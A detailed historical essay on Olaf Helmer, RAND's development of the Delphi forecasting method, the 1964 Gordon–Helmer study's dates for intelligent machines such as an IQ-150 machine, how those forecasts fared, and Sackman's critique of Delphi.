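# Olaf Helmer, the Delphi method and RAND's 1964 forecasts of intelligent machines

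## Olaf Helmer and the first Delphi experiment

The Delphi method is a way of collecting forecasts and estimates from experts. Each member of a panel answers the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and ask them to answer again, repeating this for several rounds. Olaf Helmer (1910–2011), a German-born logician, developed the method with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that began in 1946 as an adviser to the US Air Force. RAND first tried it in the early 1950s, on a question about atomic bombing. In 1964 Helmer and the engineer Theodore Gordon used it for long-range forecasting, and the events they asked about included a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. The date their panel gave was an early AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of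 ability.

### From Berlin to RAND

Helmer took a doctorate at the University of Berlin in 1934 with a dissertation on the axioms of geometry, which he had begun under the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. He left Nazi Germany the same year and earned a second doctorate in London in 1936, with Bertrand Russell as one of the examiners. His subject was Russell's paradox, the contradiction in the idea of a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In 1937 Helmer moved to the United States, where he assisted the logician Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and then taught mathematics. Late in the war he did mathematical work for the military under John Williams. He followed Williams to RAND, which Williams helped found in 1946, and stayed until 1968. Much of this comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a younger colleague. In *Studies in 20th Century Philosophy*, Rescher (2005) remembers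 Helmer as more of a philosopher than a mathematician, though Helmer worked in RAND's Mathematics Division.

Before he joined RAND, Helmer worked on how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, a problem in the logic of science. In 1944 he joined Carl Hempel, a friend from Berlin, and Paul Oppenheim, a wealthy private scholar in Princeton, who were looking for a numerical "degree of confirmation". They first defined it as the weight of all the possible states of the world in which the hypothesis and the evidence both hold, divided by the weight of those in which the evidence holds. Carnap found that the weights they had chosen made it impossible to learn from experience. Suppose that every complete description of the world counts equally and that each raven is either black or not. After ten black ravens, half of the remaining possible worlds have a black eleventh raven, so the degree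 of confirmation that the next raven is black is one half, and it is still one half after a thousand black ravens.

Helmer found the solution, according to a recollection of Oppenheim's that Rescher quotes. He borrowed the statistician R. A. Fisher's idea of maximum likelihood, which is to look for the theory that would make the observed evidence most probable. If nine ravens in ten have been black, the best-fitting frequency is nine in ten, which becomes the measure of how strongly to expect the next raven to be black. The new measure changes with experience, but it breaks some of the laws of probability. For example, the value for the next two ravens both being black is 0.81 if one calculates it in one step, but about 0.82 if one updates after the first raven.

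Hempel and Oppenheim wrote "A Definition of 'Degree of Confirmation'" (1945), and Helmer and Oppenheim wrote the longer "A Syntactical Definition of Probability and of Degree of Confirmation" in the same year, but no paper carries all three names. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote the much better known "Studies in the Logic of Explanation" (1948) without Helmer. In it they argued that explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical form and differ only in whether the reasoning comes after the event or before it.

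### The case for expert judgment

Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, denied that this symmetry holds for much of science. They started from the aims of science, which are to explain and predict objectively. In an exact science such as astronomy, the same reasoning serves both aims, since the laws and positions that explain last year's eclipse also give the date of the next one. RAND reissued the paper under the longer surname Helmer had used on his Berlin dissertation, and that version, Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher (1960), counts engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences as inexact. Such fields have only loose regularities, with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, officers of the French navy before the Revolution generally came from the nobility, and a few commoners who rose to command do not refute that generalization.

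With regularities of this kind, predicting an event is a different task from explaining it. A historian explaining one officer's career can look up the patron or the war that made the difference, but a forecaster has to judge beforehand whether anything like that will intervene, and cannot work this out from theory. A forecast can still be useful without being a full explanation, because it is often enough to know which of several outcomes is most likely. Prediction in these fields can therefore be sound without a complete theory, and it can have its own methods. Helmer and Rescher proposed the systematic use of expert judgment and experiments on a model in place of the real world, such as a game in which the players act as governments.

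An expert's judgment may count as evidence even when the expert cannot fully justify it. Bernice Brown, a colleague of Helmer's at RAND, wrote in *Delphi Process* (1968) that an expert has a large store of background knowledge and a cultivated sense of what in it is relevant. A good physician can often reach the right diagnosis without being able to write down the rule behind it. One can treat such a judgment like a reading from an instrument whose workings are obscure, and rely on it as far as past readings have proved right.

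The argument is weakest on that last condition. A physician makes hundreds of diagnoses and learns how many were correct, but somebody who forecasts technology fifty years ahead makes only a handful of forecasts and may not live to see any of them tested. There is therefore no record for judging the forecaster's reliability, and success with short-range questions is at best indirect evidence of success with long-range ones. Helmer (1967) admitted most of this in *Analysis of the Future*. He wrote that it is far from obvious what we mean by calling somebody an expert, and that even with a reasonable definition, the data to measure a person's expertise may be hard to get. His defence was that decisions about the future rest on somebody's expectations in any case, so planners can either wait for a proper theory or use the judgment they have as systematically as possible. This is a fair reason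 to consult experts in an orderly way, but it doesn't establish how far to trust their forecasts.

One substitute for a track record was to ask experts to rate themselves. In November 1965, twenty members of the business faculty at the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast ten economic indices, each for the last quarter of that year and for the whole of 1966. They also ranked their own competence on each index. Helmer compared the median answer of those who had ranked themselves highest with the median of the whole group, and found the former more accurate in about two-thirds of the twenty cases. He thought this quite promising. However, chance alone would produce a result about as good roughly one time in ten, and the twenty cases were far from independent. Norman Dalkey, another RAND logician, was more guarded. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, reported that self-ratings in general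 had no significant correlation with an individual's accuracy, although a subgroup of the more confident usually did slightly better than the whole panel.

### How the procedure works

The older way to combine the opinions of several experts was to hold a meeting. Helmer objected that meetings tend to end in a compromise shaped too much by the person with the most authority or the loudest voice. People also dislike abandoning a view they have stated in public, and they drift towards the majority. Dalkey pointed to experiments with small groups in which the member who talked the most largely determined the group's opinion, and members' influence had no significant correlation with their competence.

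Delphi replaces the meeting with questionnaires and relies on two statistics. The median is the middle answer, and the quartile range spans the middle half of the answers. Suppose seven people forecast an event for 1970, 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2050. The median is 1985 and the quartile range runs from 1975 to 2000. If the last person had answered 2500, neither figure would change, but the average would jump from 1993 to 2057. The quartile range measures how much people disagree with each other, not how unsure each person is. If all seven had answered 1985, the range would be zero, even if each of them thought the true date could easily be thirty years off.

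The procedure below follows Helmer's 1967 description. The example, an estimate of the world's population in the year 2000, comes from Brown.

1. The organisers choose a panel and question each member separately, without disclosing who gave which answer. Anonymity keeps rank and eloquence out of the result, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment.
2. In the first round each member gives a number. Numbers are easy to compare, and the organisers can summarise them without having to interpret anybody's prose.
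3. In the second round the organisers report the median and the quartile range, and members may revise their answers. Anyone whose new answer falls outside the quartile range has to give a reason. Helmer found that this burden led people without strong convictions to move towards the median, while those who had a good argument tended to stay put and defend it.
4. In the third round the panel receives a summary of the reasons. Low estimates of the population rested on better birth control and on losses from war and disease, among other things, and high ones on advances in medicine and agriculture. The purpose is to make members consider points they had overlooked or dismissed too quickly. They revise again, and those still outside the range explain why the opposing arguments fail to persuade them.
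5. In the fourth round the members see these criticisms and give a final answer. The organisers take the median as the answer of the panel. Because a statistic does the combining, nobody has to give in for the sake of agreement, and Dalkey regarded some remaining spread as the normal outcome.

Helmer reported that answers converged in most applications, and he presumed that convincing arguments were the cause. In a few cases the panel split into two camps, which he thought might be using different data or interpreting the same data differently. But the rules also favour convergence, because a member whose answer is inside the interquartile range does not have to explain it, so moving towards the median takes the least work.

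RAND's own tests give some support to this suspicion. In 1964 Brown and Helmer put twenty questions that an almanac could answer to a group of 23 people and a control group of 11. The control group received no feedback before the second round, not even a reminder of their own first answers. Dalkey reports that the control group's answers narrowed about as much as the other group's on all but two questions, and that their second answers were just as accurate. Much of the narrowing seems to have come from merely thinking again. The second quartile range lay inside the first on all twenty questions in the group that received feedback, but on only thirteen in the control group. Feedback had apparently kept people near the group's first answers, which helps only if the true answer lies there.

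The tests gave rather more support to the case for anonymity. In the summer of 1967 ten graduate students at RAND, in two groups of five, answered half of twenty questions by questionnaire and the other half in structured discussions. Dalkey had expected the discussions to produce better estimates, since people can exchange more information face to face. The questionnaire answers were, if anything, somewhat more accurate, though only one measure showed a significant difference. Second-round answers were also more accurate than fourth-round answers. Dalkey wondered whether the students were tired, or whether all the useful information had already come out by the second round.

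### Seven experts and the bombing of American industry

The first experiment predated all of these tests and the theory. Dalkey and Helmer described it in a secret RAND memorandum dated November 1951, several years before Rescher arrived. An abridged account became public only about ten years later and appeared in the journal *Management Science* in 1963. Dalkey and Helmer wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that the aim was to obtain the most reliable consensus of opinion from a group of experts.

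The panel had to choose the best set of American industrial targets for a Soviet attack and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce munitions output by a prescribed amount. Its seven members were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires at intervals of about a week. According to Brown, the organisers interviewed each expert after the first questionnaire and asked for the reasoning behind the estimate and a breakdown of the bombs by industry. They held further interviews after the third questionnaire to clear up ambiguities.

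The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, a ratio of a hundred to one. By the end the range was 167 to 360, or a little more than two to one, according to heise online's history column *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The column's title overstates the question, since the panel was estimating damage to munitions production. Brown puts the final ratio at about three to one. A correction by the organisers probably accounts for the difference. Dayé's *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (2020) tabulates both "final" and "corrected final" estimates, and the narrower range is most likely the corrected one. If so, the panel's own agreement was somewhat looser than the figures of 167 and 360 suggest.

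Even three to one is a striking change from a hundred to one, but without a control group it is hard to say what caused it. Informed people who differ by a factor of a hundred may well be answering different questions, and interviews that clear up ambiguities would bring their numbers together without making anybody a better judge of bombing. The experts had also reached similar totals for different attacks. Brown notes that their target systems were quite distinct and that steel was the only industry on every list. Nobody could check the answer, and Dalkey wrote that on questions of this sort, all one can say is that opinions converge. He put more value on a by-product, the skeleton of a mathematical model of strategic bombing that emerged from the experts' explanations and that RAND later worked out in great detail.

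### From RAND to the Institute for the Future

Delphi did not spread much beyond RAND until Helmer published *Social Technology* (1966), written with Brown and Gordon, which reprinted the 1964 forecasting study as an appendix. By then Helmer believed that expert panels, mathematical models and simulation would soon revolutionize the social sciences. In a 1966 project on education, he and his colleagues asked respondents to divide an imaginary budget of ten billion dollars among nearly a hundred proposed reforms. Brown says the respondents found this difficult even though they were used to making decisions. Helmer extended simulation to what people would come to care about in "Simulating the Values of the Future", a chapter in *Values and the Future* (1969), which Rescher edited with the philosopher Kurt Baier. By then he had left RAND. According to heise online, he and Paul Baran, a computer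 specialist there, were unhappy that policymakers ignored the researchers' proposals on Vietnam. In 1968 they founded the Institute for the Future with Gordon and Arnold Kramish, another RAND colleague. Helmer thought it important to use the new methods for the public good and not only for military strategy, according to Wagner's obituary, *Olaf Helmer, Futures Pioneer* (2011). In 1973 he moved to the University of Southern California as professor of futures research, his name for the systematic study of possible futures as an aid to planning.

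## The 1964 study and its dates for intelligent machines

In 1963 Helmer and Theodore Gordon, then a consultant to RAND, used Delphi, which had earlier been applied to bombing, to forecast the state of the world ten to fifty years ahead. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) covered six subjects, each with its own panel: scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, progress in space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer wanted to map out possible futures rather than predict a single one. They admitted that such a study could not uncover truly unexpected breakthroughs, so it mainly estimated dates for developments that people could already imagine.

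### The panels and their questions

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them returned at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five were on RAND's staff and seven were consultants to it, so just over half had ties to RAND, which ran the study. Engineers were the largest group, with 20, followed by 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and 12 economists. Five respondents were writers. Respondents from outside RAND included the science fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, who invented holography, the mathematician Richard Hamming, known for error-correcting codes, and Carl Hempel, Helmer's old collaborator on degrees of confirmation. Gordon and Helmer did not say who sat on which panel, so readers can't tell which of these people gave dates for intelligent machines.

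Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. The organisers reduced the replies to 49 items. In round two, respondents divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods to show how likely each development was to arrive in each one, and the organisers calculated a 50% date from their answers. For example, if a respondent gave a development a 20% chance of arriving by 1975, 20% between 1975 and 1985, and 20% between 1985 and 1995, the running total would reach 50% halfway through the last decade, so the 50% date would be about 1990. Later questionnaires asked for this year directly, and often also for the year by which the respondent would be 90% confident.

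The organisers had a good deal of influence over which questions stayed in the study. After round two they judged that the science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on ten of its 49 items. They picked 17 of the other 39 for further questioning and dropped the rest. When they suspected that panellists disagreed only because of different readings of a question, they reworded the question for the next round.

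### The machine forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts about machines and the median of the respondents' 50% dates for each. Gordon and Helmer showed most of their results as bars on a chart, ordered by median date, and printed exact figures for only some of them. Where the table has "between", the two years are the nearest printed medians on either side.

| Development | Panel | Median | Quartile range |
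|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | Science | between 1971 and 1975 | – |
| Language translator with correct grammar | Automation | between 1974 and 1979 | – |
| Automation of office work and services, displacing 25% of the workforce | Automation | between 1974 and 1979 | – |
| Widespread automatic decisions at management level, for industrial and national planning | Automation | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
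| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Automation | between 1979 and 1990 | – |
| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection and housework | Automation | between 1979 and 1990 | – |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |

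The second questionnaire told respondents to date a gradual change from the time when its effect on society would no longer be negligible, which could be long before most people felt it. Gordon and Helmer later listed this among their mistakes, because they thought they should not have asked for one specific date for something that happens bit by bit.

A median can also hide disagreement within a panel. Half of the automation panel expected automatic decisions in management by 1979, but a quarter did not expect them until after 1997. A minority thought automatic diagnosis from medical symptoms would take more than 25 years. They argued that some symptoms are hard to quantify, and that bacteria and viruses adapt, so doctors would have to keep revising the judgments behind the diagnosis.

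Respondents disagreed most about the brain–computer link. On the science panel the upper quartile was "never", which means that about a quarter of the respondents or more saw no date by which the link would have an even chance of being achieved. The medians of the two panels were only ten years apart, but this is not independent confirmation, because the organisers sent everybody the questionnaires of all six panels and some people volunteered answers to other panels' questionnaires.

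### A machine with an IQ above 150

The IQ forecast began in round two, when the automation panel considered whether computing machines might become the most significant intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with a much narrower forecast of a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". In round four they defined comprehension behaviouristically, as the ability to respond to questions in printed English, possibly with diagrams.

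| Round | Event | Questionnaires returned | Median | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Machines become the most significant intelligence on earth | 10 | about 2030 | upper end "never" |
| 3 | A machine comprehends IQ tests and scores above 150 | 15 | 1995 | 1985–2025 |
| 4 | The same, with comprehension defined by behaviour | 19 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |

Gordon and Helmer offered these figures as an example of what they had hoped to achieve by sharpening a question, and remarked that the figures "speak for themselves". The figures are weak evidence that anybody changed their mind, because most of the movement came between rounds two and three, when the event being forecast changed. A machine could do brilliantly on an IQ test and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth, so the same person could, without contradiction, give 1995 for the first and 2030 for the second.

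The science panel's second questionnaire had also included the original event, in almost the same words. In round three the organisers reported a consensus that it would not happen within fifty years, if ever, and listed it as a settled question along with the use of telepathy for communication. They then dropped the subject, and the science panel never dated the IQ machine. The study therefore contains both an early date for a machine that passes a test and considerable scepticism about machines overtaking people in general, but the final charts show only the date for the test.

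The smaller shift from 1995 to 1990 is also hard to interpret. The new definition made the task easier for anyone who had taken "comprehends" to require real understanding. The panel's membership had also changed. Of the 26 people who took part in the automation panel, only four answered all four questionnaires, and eleven answered just one. At least four of the 19 people in round four had not answered round three.

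Four newcomers are enough to account for the shift, even if nobody in the original group revised an answer. With fifteen answers in order of date, the median is the eighth. If four people join and all give early dates, the median of the nineteen answers is the tenth, which is the sixth of the original fifteen. The original lower quartile, around the fourth answer, was 1985, and the eighth answer was 1995, so the sixth could easily have been 1990.

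Persuasion may have played some part. Before round four, the organisers passed on a minority opinion that the machine would arrive within twenty years, because by then researchers would have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. The median then moved in that direction. Separating the effect of this argument from that of the newcomers would require comparing the answers of people who took part both times. Gordon and Helmer did this for the war panel, whose estimates of the chance of a major war fell between June 1963 and January 1964, and found that nobody who answered both the first and last questionnaires had raised their ten-year estimate. They reported no such comparison for the IQ machine.

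The same doubt applies to some of the largest changes in the study. The science panel first put "popular use of personality control drugs" at 2050. After two rewordings, the question covered only socially accepted, non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol, and the median was 1983. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that better wording had narrowed the spread of answers in cases like this, but they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

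### How much the panels disagreed

For questions asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as long as the original. The automation panel converged least, with a typical ratio of 0.73, against roughly 0.6 on the science, space and weapons panels. The range for the IQ machine shrank unusually far for its panel, from 40 years in round three to 16 in round four. These ratios leave out the questions that Gordon and Helmer dropped after one widely scattered set of answers. They acknowledged that they could not guess whether opinions on those questions would have converged.

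They also found a rule of thumb for how disagreement grew as the predicted dates got further away. If the median date of an event was *x* years in the future, its quartile range ran on average from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x* years ahead. The range was therefore about *x* years long, with more of it after the median than before. An event with a median of 2000 was 36 years away in 1964, so its range would run from 24 to 60 years ahead, or 1988 to 2024.

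For the IQ machine, the round-four median of 1990 makes *x* equal to 26, so the rule gives a range from about 1981 to 2007. The actual range, 1984 to 2000, was ten years shorter. In round three, the median was 1995 and the rule would have given 1985 to 2016, but the upper quartile was 2025. The panel was thus more divided than usual in round three and less divided in round four. The clearer question may explain this change as much as any growing agreement about computers.

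The 90% dates give some idea of how unsure the respondents themselves were. Among events with a median no later than 2000, the 90% date was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. On that pattern, a respondent who gave the IQ machine an even chance of existing by 1990 would have been 90% confident of it only by about 2011. That is eleven years after the end of the panel's final quartile range, 1984 to 2000, so a reader who took that range as the likely window would have been more confident than the respondents were.

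### Colleagues and unemployment

Gordon and Helmer wrote that several of the ideas had surprised them, including the merging of human and machine intelligence and the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. The science panel had rated eight possible trends in the way people do science, one of which was this role for computers. The panel strongly agreed that four of the trends were both desirable and likely, including automated retrieval of information and more support for basic research, but the use of computers as colleagues was not one of the four. Gordon and Helmer still included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the year 2000. Their sketch of 2100, which they offered only as a picture of what thoughtful people found conceivable, added brain–computer links and household robots.

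Almost all members of the automation panel considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that suitable measures would prevent severe disruption. The second questionnaire included a yes-or-no question about upheaval, and only ten people returned it. If the one-third figure comes from that questionnaire, it represents three or four people.

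Others took a similar view in 1964. The Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), a public statement on automation, weapons and human rights, described a productive system that "requires progressively less human labor". In *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, Bellman (1964), at RAND, expected people to move into personal and some professional services as machines took over routine occupations, and urged the country to face the problem instead of hoping it would take care of itself. One of Gordon and Helmer's respondents, however, saw no relation between the level of technology and the level of employment, and thought that technology was changing no faster than it had for the past hundred years.

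The automation panel proposed ten remedies and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and probability of being adopted. New types of employment, retraining and vocational training ranked near the top, and a 20% shorter work week ranked lower. Laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last, because the panel considered them almost useless, undesirable and unlikely. The three ratings were closely correlated across the list. This could mean that good policies tend to be adopted, or equally that respondents found it hard to separate what they expected from what they wanted.

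Gordon and Helmer were more pessimistic than most of the panel. They wrote that an automated economy would probably need only the ablest people to manage it, and that life might become "economically useless" for a majority of the population. Earning a living might become a privilege rather than a necessity. Society might have to invent leisure activities that gave people's lives new meaning, and to protect some services from automation, the remedy the panel had ranked last.

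The panel's dates strengthen this concern. Its median date for office automation that would displace a quarter of the workforce was in the 1970s. Its median date for international agreements guaranteeing everyone in the world an economic minimum, funded by the wealth from automation, was 2024, with a quartile range from 2018 to 2100. On these forecasts, the gains from automation would reach the world's poor decades after the first large losses of work. Gordon and Helmer did not make this comparison, but they did call for "far-sighted and profoundly revolutionary measures".

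Neither the panels' forecasts nor Gordon and Helmer's comments on them include a warning that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The two men listed four areas that would need a major effort to avoid disaster: war, the unequal distribution of resources, the social effects of automation, and the misuse of genetic engineering. The weapons panel considered battlefield computers and robot sentries as military capabilities, not as systems that might act against their owners' wishes. The question about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth was the most likely to raise the issue, but it had disappeared by the final round.

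Helmer was more hopeful about computers when he wrote under his own name three years later. In *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo, he sorted developments by how likely they were by 2000. He considered automated translation virtually certain. Highly intelligent machines that would work as effective collaborators of scientists and engineers were "very probable", and a direct link between brain and computer had a good chance. This fits the panels' medians fairly well, which were before 2000 for the IQ machine and after 2000 for the brain link. The paper contains no warning about controlling highly intelligent machines.

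His optimism rested largely on what computers would do for research. He expected the number of scientists to grow at least fivefold by the end of the century, and better instruments and computers to at least double each scientist's output, for a tenfold increase in total scientific output. In this calculation, computers make human researchers more productive but do no research of their own. In *The Future of Science*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) likewise expected an "increasingly symbiotic relationship between man and machine" to help produce breakthroughs, including solutions to social and political problems.

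Helmer often used "symbiosis" to mean something more modest than wires in the brain. In the Tokyo paper he used the word for easier programming and for screens on which designers could build moving images of their ideas as they worked. He also imagined specialists all over the world reaching a consensus through consoles connected to a central computer and electronic data banks. He thought the Delphi method of the 1960s was a primitive precursor of that network.

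## How the forecasts held up, and what critics said of the method

### How to score a 50% date

A fair test of 50% dates needs many of them, because a single one cannot be right or wrong. A respondent who gave the IQ machine an even chance of existing by 1990 would not be proved wrong by either outcome. About half of a well-calibrated panel's events should happen by their median dates. If far fewer do, the panel was too optimistic.

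It is often hard to say whether an event has happened. Gordon and Helmer conceded that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous. A simple count also treats a one-year miss the same as a forty-year miss. The table below therefore gives the main evidence along with the score. "Early" means the panel's date was too early.

| Development | Median | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
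| Automated language translators | 1971–1975 | The US Air Force used Systran, a Russian–English system with crude output, from 1970 | Roughly right |
| Translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Reliably fluent translation came with neural networks, around 2016 | Early |
| Office automation that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | US employment grew from about 69 million in 1964 to about 99 million in 1979 | Early |
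| Widespread automatic decisions at management level | 1979 | Computers controlled stocks and schedules, but it is unclear which of these decisions count | Unscorable |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | In a 1979 evaluation, the Stanford program MYCIN did as well as specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis | Roughly right |
| Widespread robot services | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners became popular after 2002, but they do only one household job | Early |
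| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | ChatGPT scored 155 on the verbal part of a standard test in 2023 | Early |
| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 and 2020 | Implants let paralysed people control computers, which restores an ability and does not extend intelligence | Early |

Some of these scores depend on how the forecasts are read. The score for "displacement" is based on loss of work, but the word could also mean moving from one occupation to another, which would be very hard to count. If the panel meant use in ordinary clinics, the medical forecast was too early, because MYCIN never went into routine use.

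On these readings, two of the seven scorable developments arrived by about their median dates. That count alone is weak evidence of optimism, since seven coin tosses would give two heads or fewer about 23% of the time. The score also depends on which forecasts are included. The automation panel put both a direct link between shops and banks for checking credit and the automated retrieval of legal information between 1974 and 1979. The legal database Lexis opened in 1973. The card network that became Visa began to authorise purchases electronically that year, and terminals in shops followed by the end of the decade. Including these two developments makes the score four out of nine, close to what a calibrated panel would get.

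The panels did well on narrow tasks that could be specified in advance, such as looking up a statute. Their forecasts were decades too early for tasks in which a machine had to handle unpredictable situations, such as housework or ordinary language. At least one forecast may have been too late. Centralised wiretapping came last on the automation chart, with a median date of 2024 or later, but documents leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was already collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Whether that forecast was wrong depends on whether "wiretapping" includes collecting call records.

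### A machine with an IQ above 150

About one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150 on the usual scale. Under the final 1964 wording, a machine only had to answer questions printed in English, "possibly accompanied by diagrams".

Specialised programs were the first to come close. In 2012, researchers at the University of Gothenburg announced a program that scored 150 on IQ-test problems such as continuing a series of numbers. That score falls just short of the forecast's "above 150", and a program built for number series does not meet the requirement to read questions in English.

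ChatGPT has a much better claim. In March 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen reported in *Scientific American* that it had a verbal IQ of 155, based on five parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used tests, though it failed simple riddles. The full test includes visual puzzles, which ChatGPT could not see at the time, so a strict reader might want a later date, but the word "possibly" in the definition seems to make diagrams optional. Test items may also have appeared in ChatGPT's training text, but the definition is purely about behaviour, so 2023 is a reasonable date.

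That is 33 years after the panel's median forecast and twelve years after 2011, the year by which respondents would have been 90% confident if they had followed the study's usual pattern.

### RAND's look back, and another set of forecasts

RAND's short, informal review of the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counted automated translators, artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the successes. It mostly ignores the predicted dates, so a forecast that came true forty years late would still count as a success. Oral contraceptives were also a very safe prediction, because they were already on sale in the United States in 1964.

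The panel only estimated when gravity control would arrive. Gordon and Helmer added the idea of using it to lift enemy troops off the ground, in a column of possible military uses that they labelled as their own extrapolation. Bauman wrongly attributes the idea to a panellist.

The clearest failure in the review is the population forecast. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when the true figure was about 6.1 billion, and about 8 billion in 2100, though the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020. Gordon and Helmer noted at the time that the panel's figures were well below an extrapolation of past growth. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have taken the 3.1 billion people of 1963 to about 6.4 billion in 2000, much closer to the true figure than the panel's forecast.

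A better-documented comparison is the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% had an average rating that counted as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst.

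A score of 45% would be excellent for a list of even bets, but Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than that. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found in favour of each item and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these opinions. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they also gave a separate list of "less likely" developments, with chances that work out at between 17% and 83%. This suggests that they gave each item on the main list a chance of more than 83%, and so were badly overconfident. The 1964 panels look better by comparison, partly because they made a much weaker claim, giving dates by which they thought a development had a 50% chance of happening.

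### Tests on questions with known answers

Long-range forecasts take decades to score, so RAND also tested Delphi on questions that its researchers could check. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reported experiments from 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. They did not know the answers but had some relevant knowledge, which Dalkey thought made the task similar to giving an expert opinion. Answers to the same question often differed by a factor of ten thousand.

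After the students saw the median and quartiles of the first round, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. It improved in 64% of the cases where it changed, which is better than chance, but the improvement was small. The comparison also does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking about a question twice, which mattered in RAND's earlier test with a control group.

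Dalkey found that part of the improvement arose because people who kept their first answer tended to have been more accurate than people who changed it. Suppose the true answer is 100, five people who keep their answers average 120, and five who are less sure average 300. The group's average is 210. If the less sure five then move to 210, the new average is 165, which is closer to the truth even though nobody has learned anything about the subject. The process works only if the people who keep their answers know more. On almanac questions they usually did, but this gives little reason to trust the most stubborn forecasters of events thirty years away.

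In one experiment, a group that exchanged reasons in the usual way was no more accurate than a control group that saw only the statistics. Helmer had presumed that this exchange of reasons caused the convergence.

The evidence favored anonymity over discussion. In the 1967 comparison, questionnaires gave more accurate answers than structured discussions on 13 of 20 questions. In a later experiment, 23 people answered alone, answered again after seeing the group's statistics, and then talked in groups of two or three. Seeing the statistics improved the median answer on eight questions and worsened it on four, while discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

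Dalkey and Brown moved closer to real forecasting in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (1971). They gave 151 students, in eight groups, a total of 40 questions about events up to six months ahead. Even over this short period, eight of the questions could not be scored, because the answer was too complicated to obtain or the wording did not match any published statistic.

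Each remaining question went to four groups, giving 128 group medians. Feedback improved 45 of them, left 69 unchanged and worsened 14, but the improvements were again small. In the four groups that gave single numbers, the typical median's error fell from a factor of about 2.7 to about 2.6. The spread of answers shrank much more than the error did, which Dalkey and Brown called overconvergence. Agreement in the first round was a useful sign of accuracy, but the extra agreement that feedback produced made the groups look more reliable than they were.

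### Sackman's critique

By the early 1970s, organisations in many countries had used Delphi in hundreds of studies. The most thorough attack on the method came from within RAND. Sackman (1974) compared it with professional standards for psychological tests and concluded that it failed nearly all of them. He recommended that governments and companies stop using it until somebody had shown experimentally that it worked. His report, *Delphi Assessment*, became the book *Delphi Critique* the following year.

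His most damaging charge was that experts' forecasts hardly differed from laymen's. For several years he had asked graduate students in a course on computers and society to put the automation and science events from the 1964 study in order of expected date. The typical student's order correlated at about 0.70 with the panel's, where 1 would mean an identical order. In Bedford's (1972) study of home communications, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar forecasts.

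This evidence shows that laymen often agree with experts, but not that they are equally accurate. Almost anyone would put automated libraries before a brain–computer link. Sackman also admitted that his classroom exercise was informal and that the students had the benefit of about six more years. He relied heavily on results that were not statistically significant. In one comparison of economic forecasts, the more experienced group was closer 20 times, the less experienced group 10 times, and they tied twice. He treated this difference as marginal, but a two-to-one advantage could be valuable, and the sample was too small to rule one out. Still, those who promoted the forecasts as expert opinion had the burden of proof, and they had not met it.

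Sackman also objected that Delphi collected snap judgments on complex matters. The 1964 questionnaires partly support this objection, since one of them covered 49 developments, from desalination to telepathy, and few people could have given each much thought. Sackman regarded the resulting agreement as a product of group suggestion. People who disliked a study could also leave it. Bedford had found that those who dropped out were considerably more critical than those who stayed, so a panel can converge partly by losing its dissenters.

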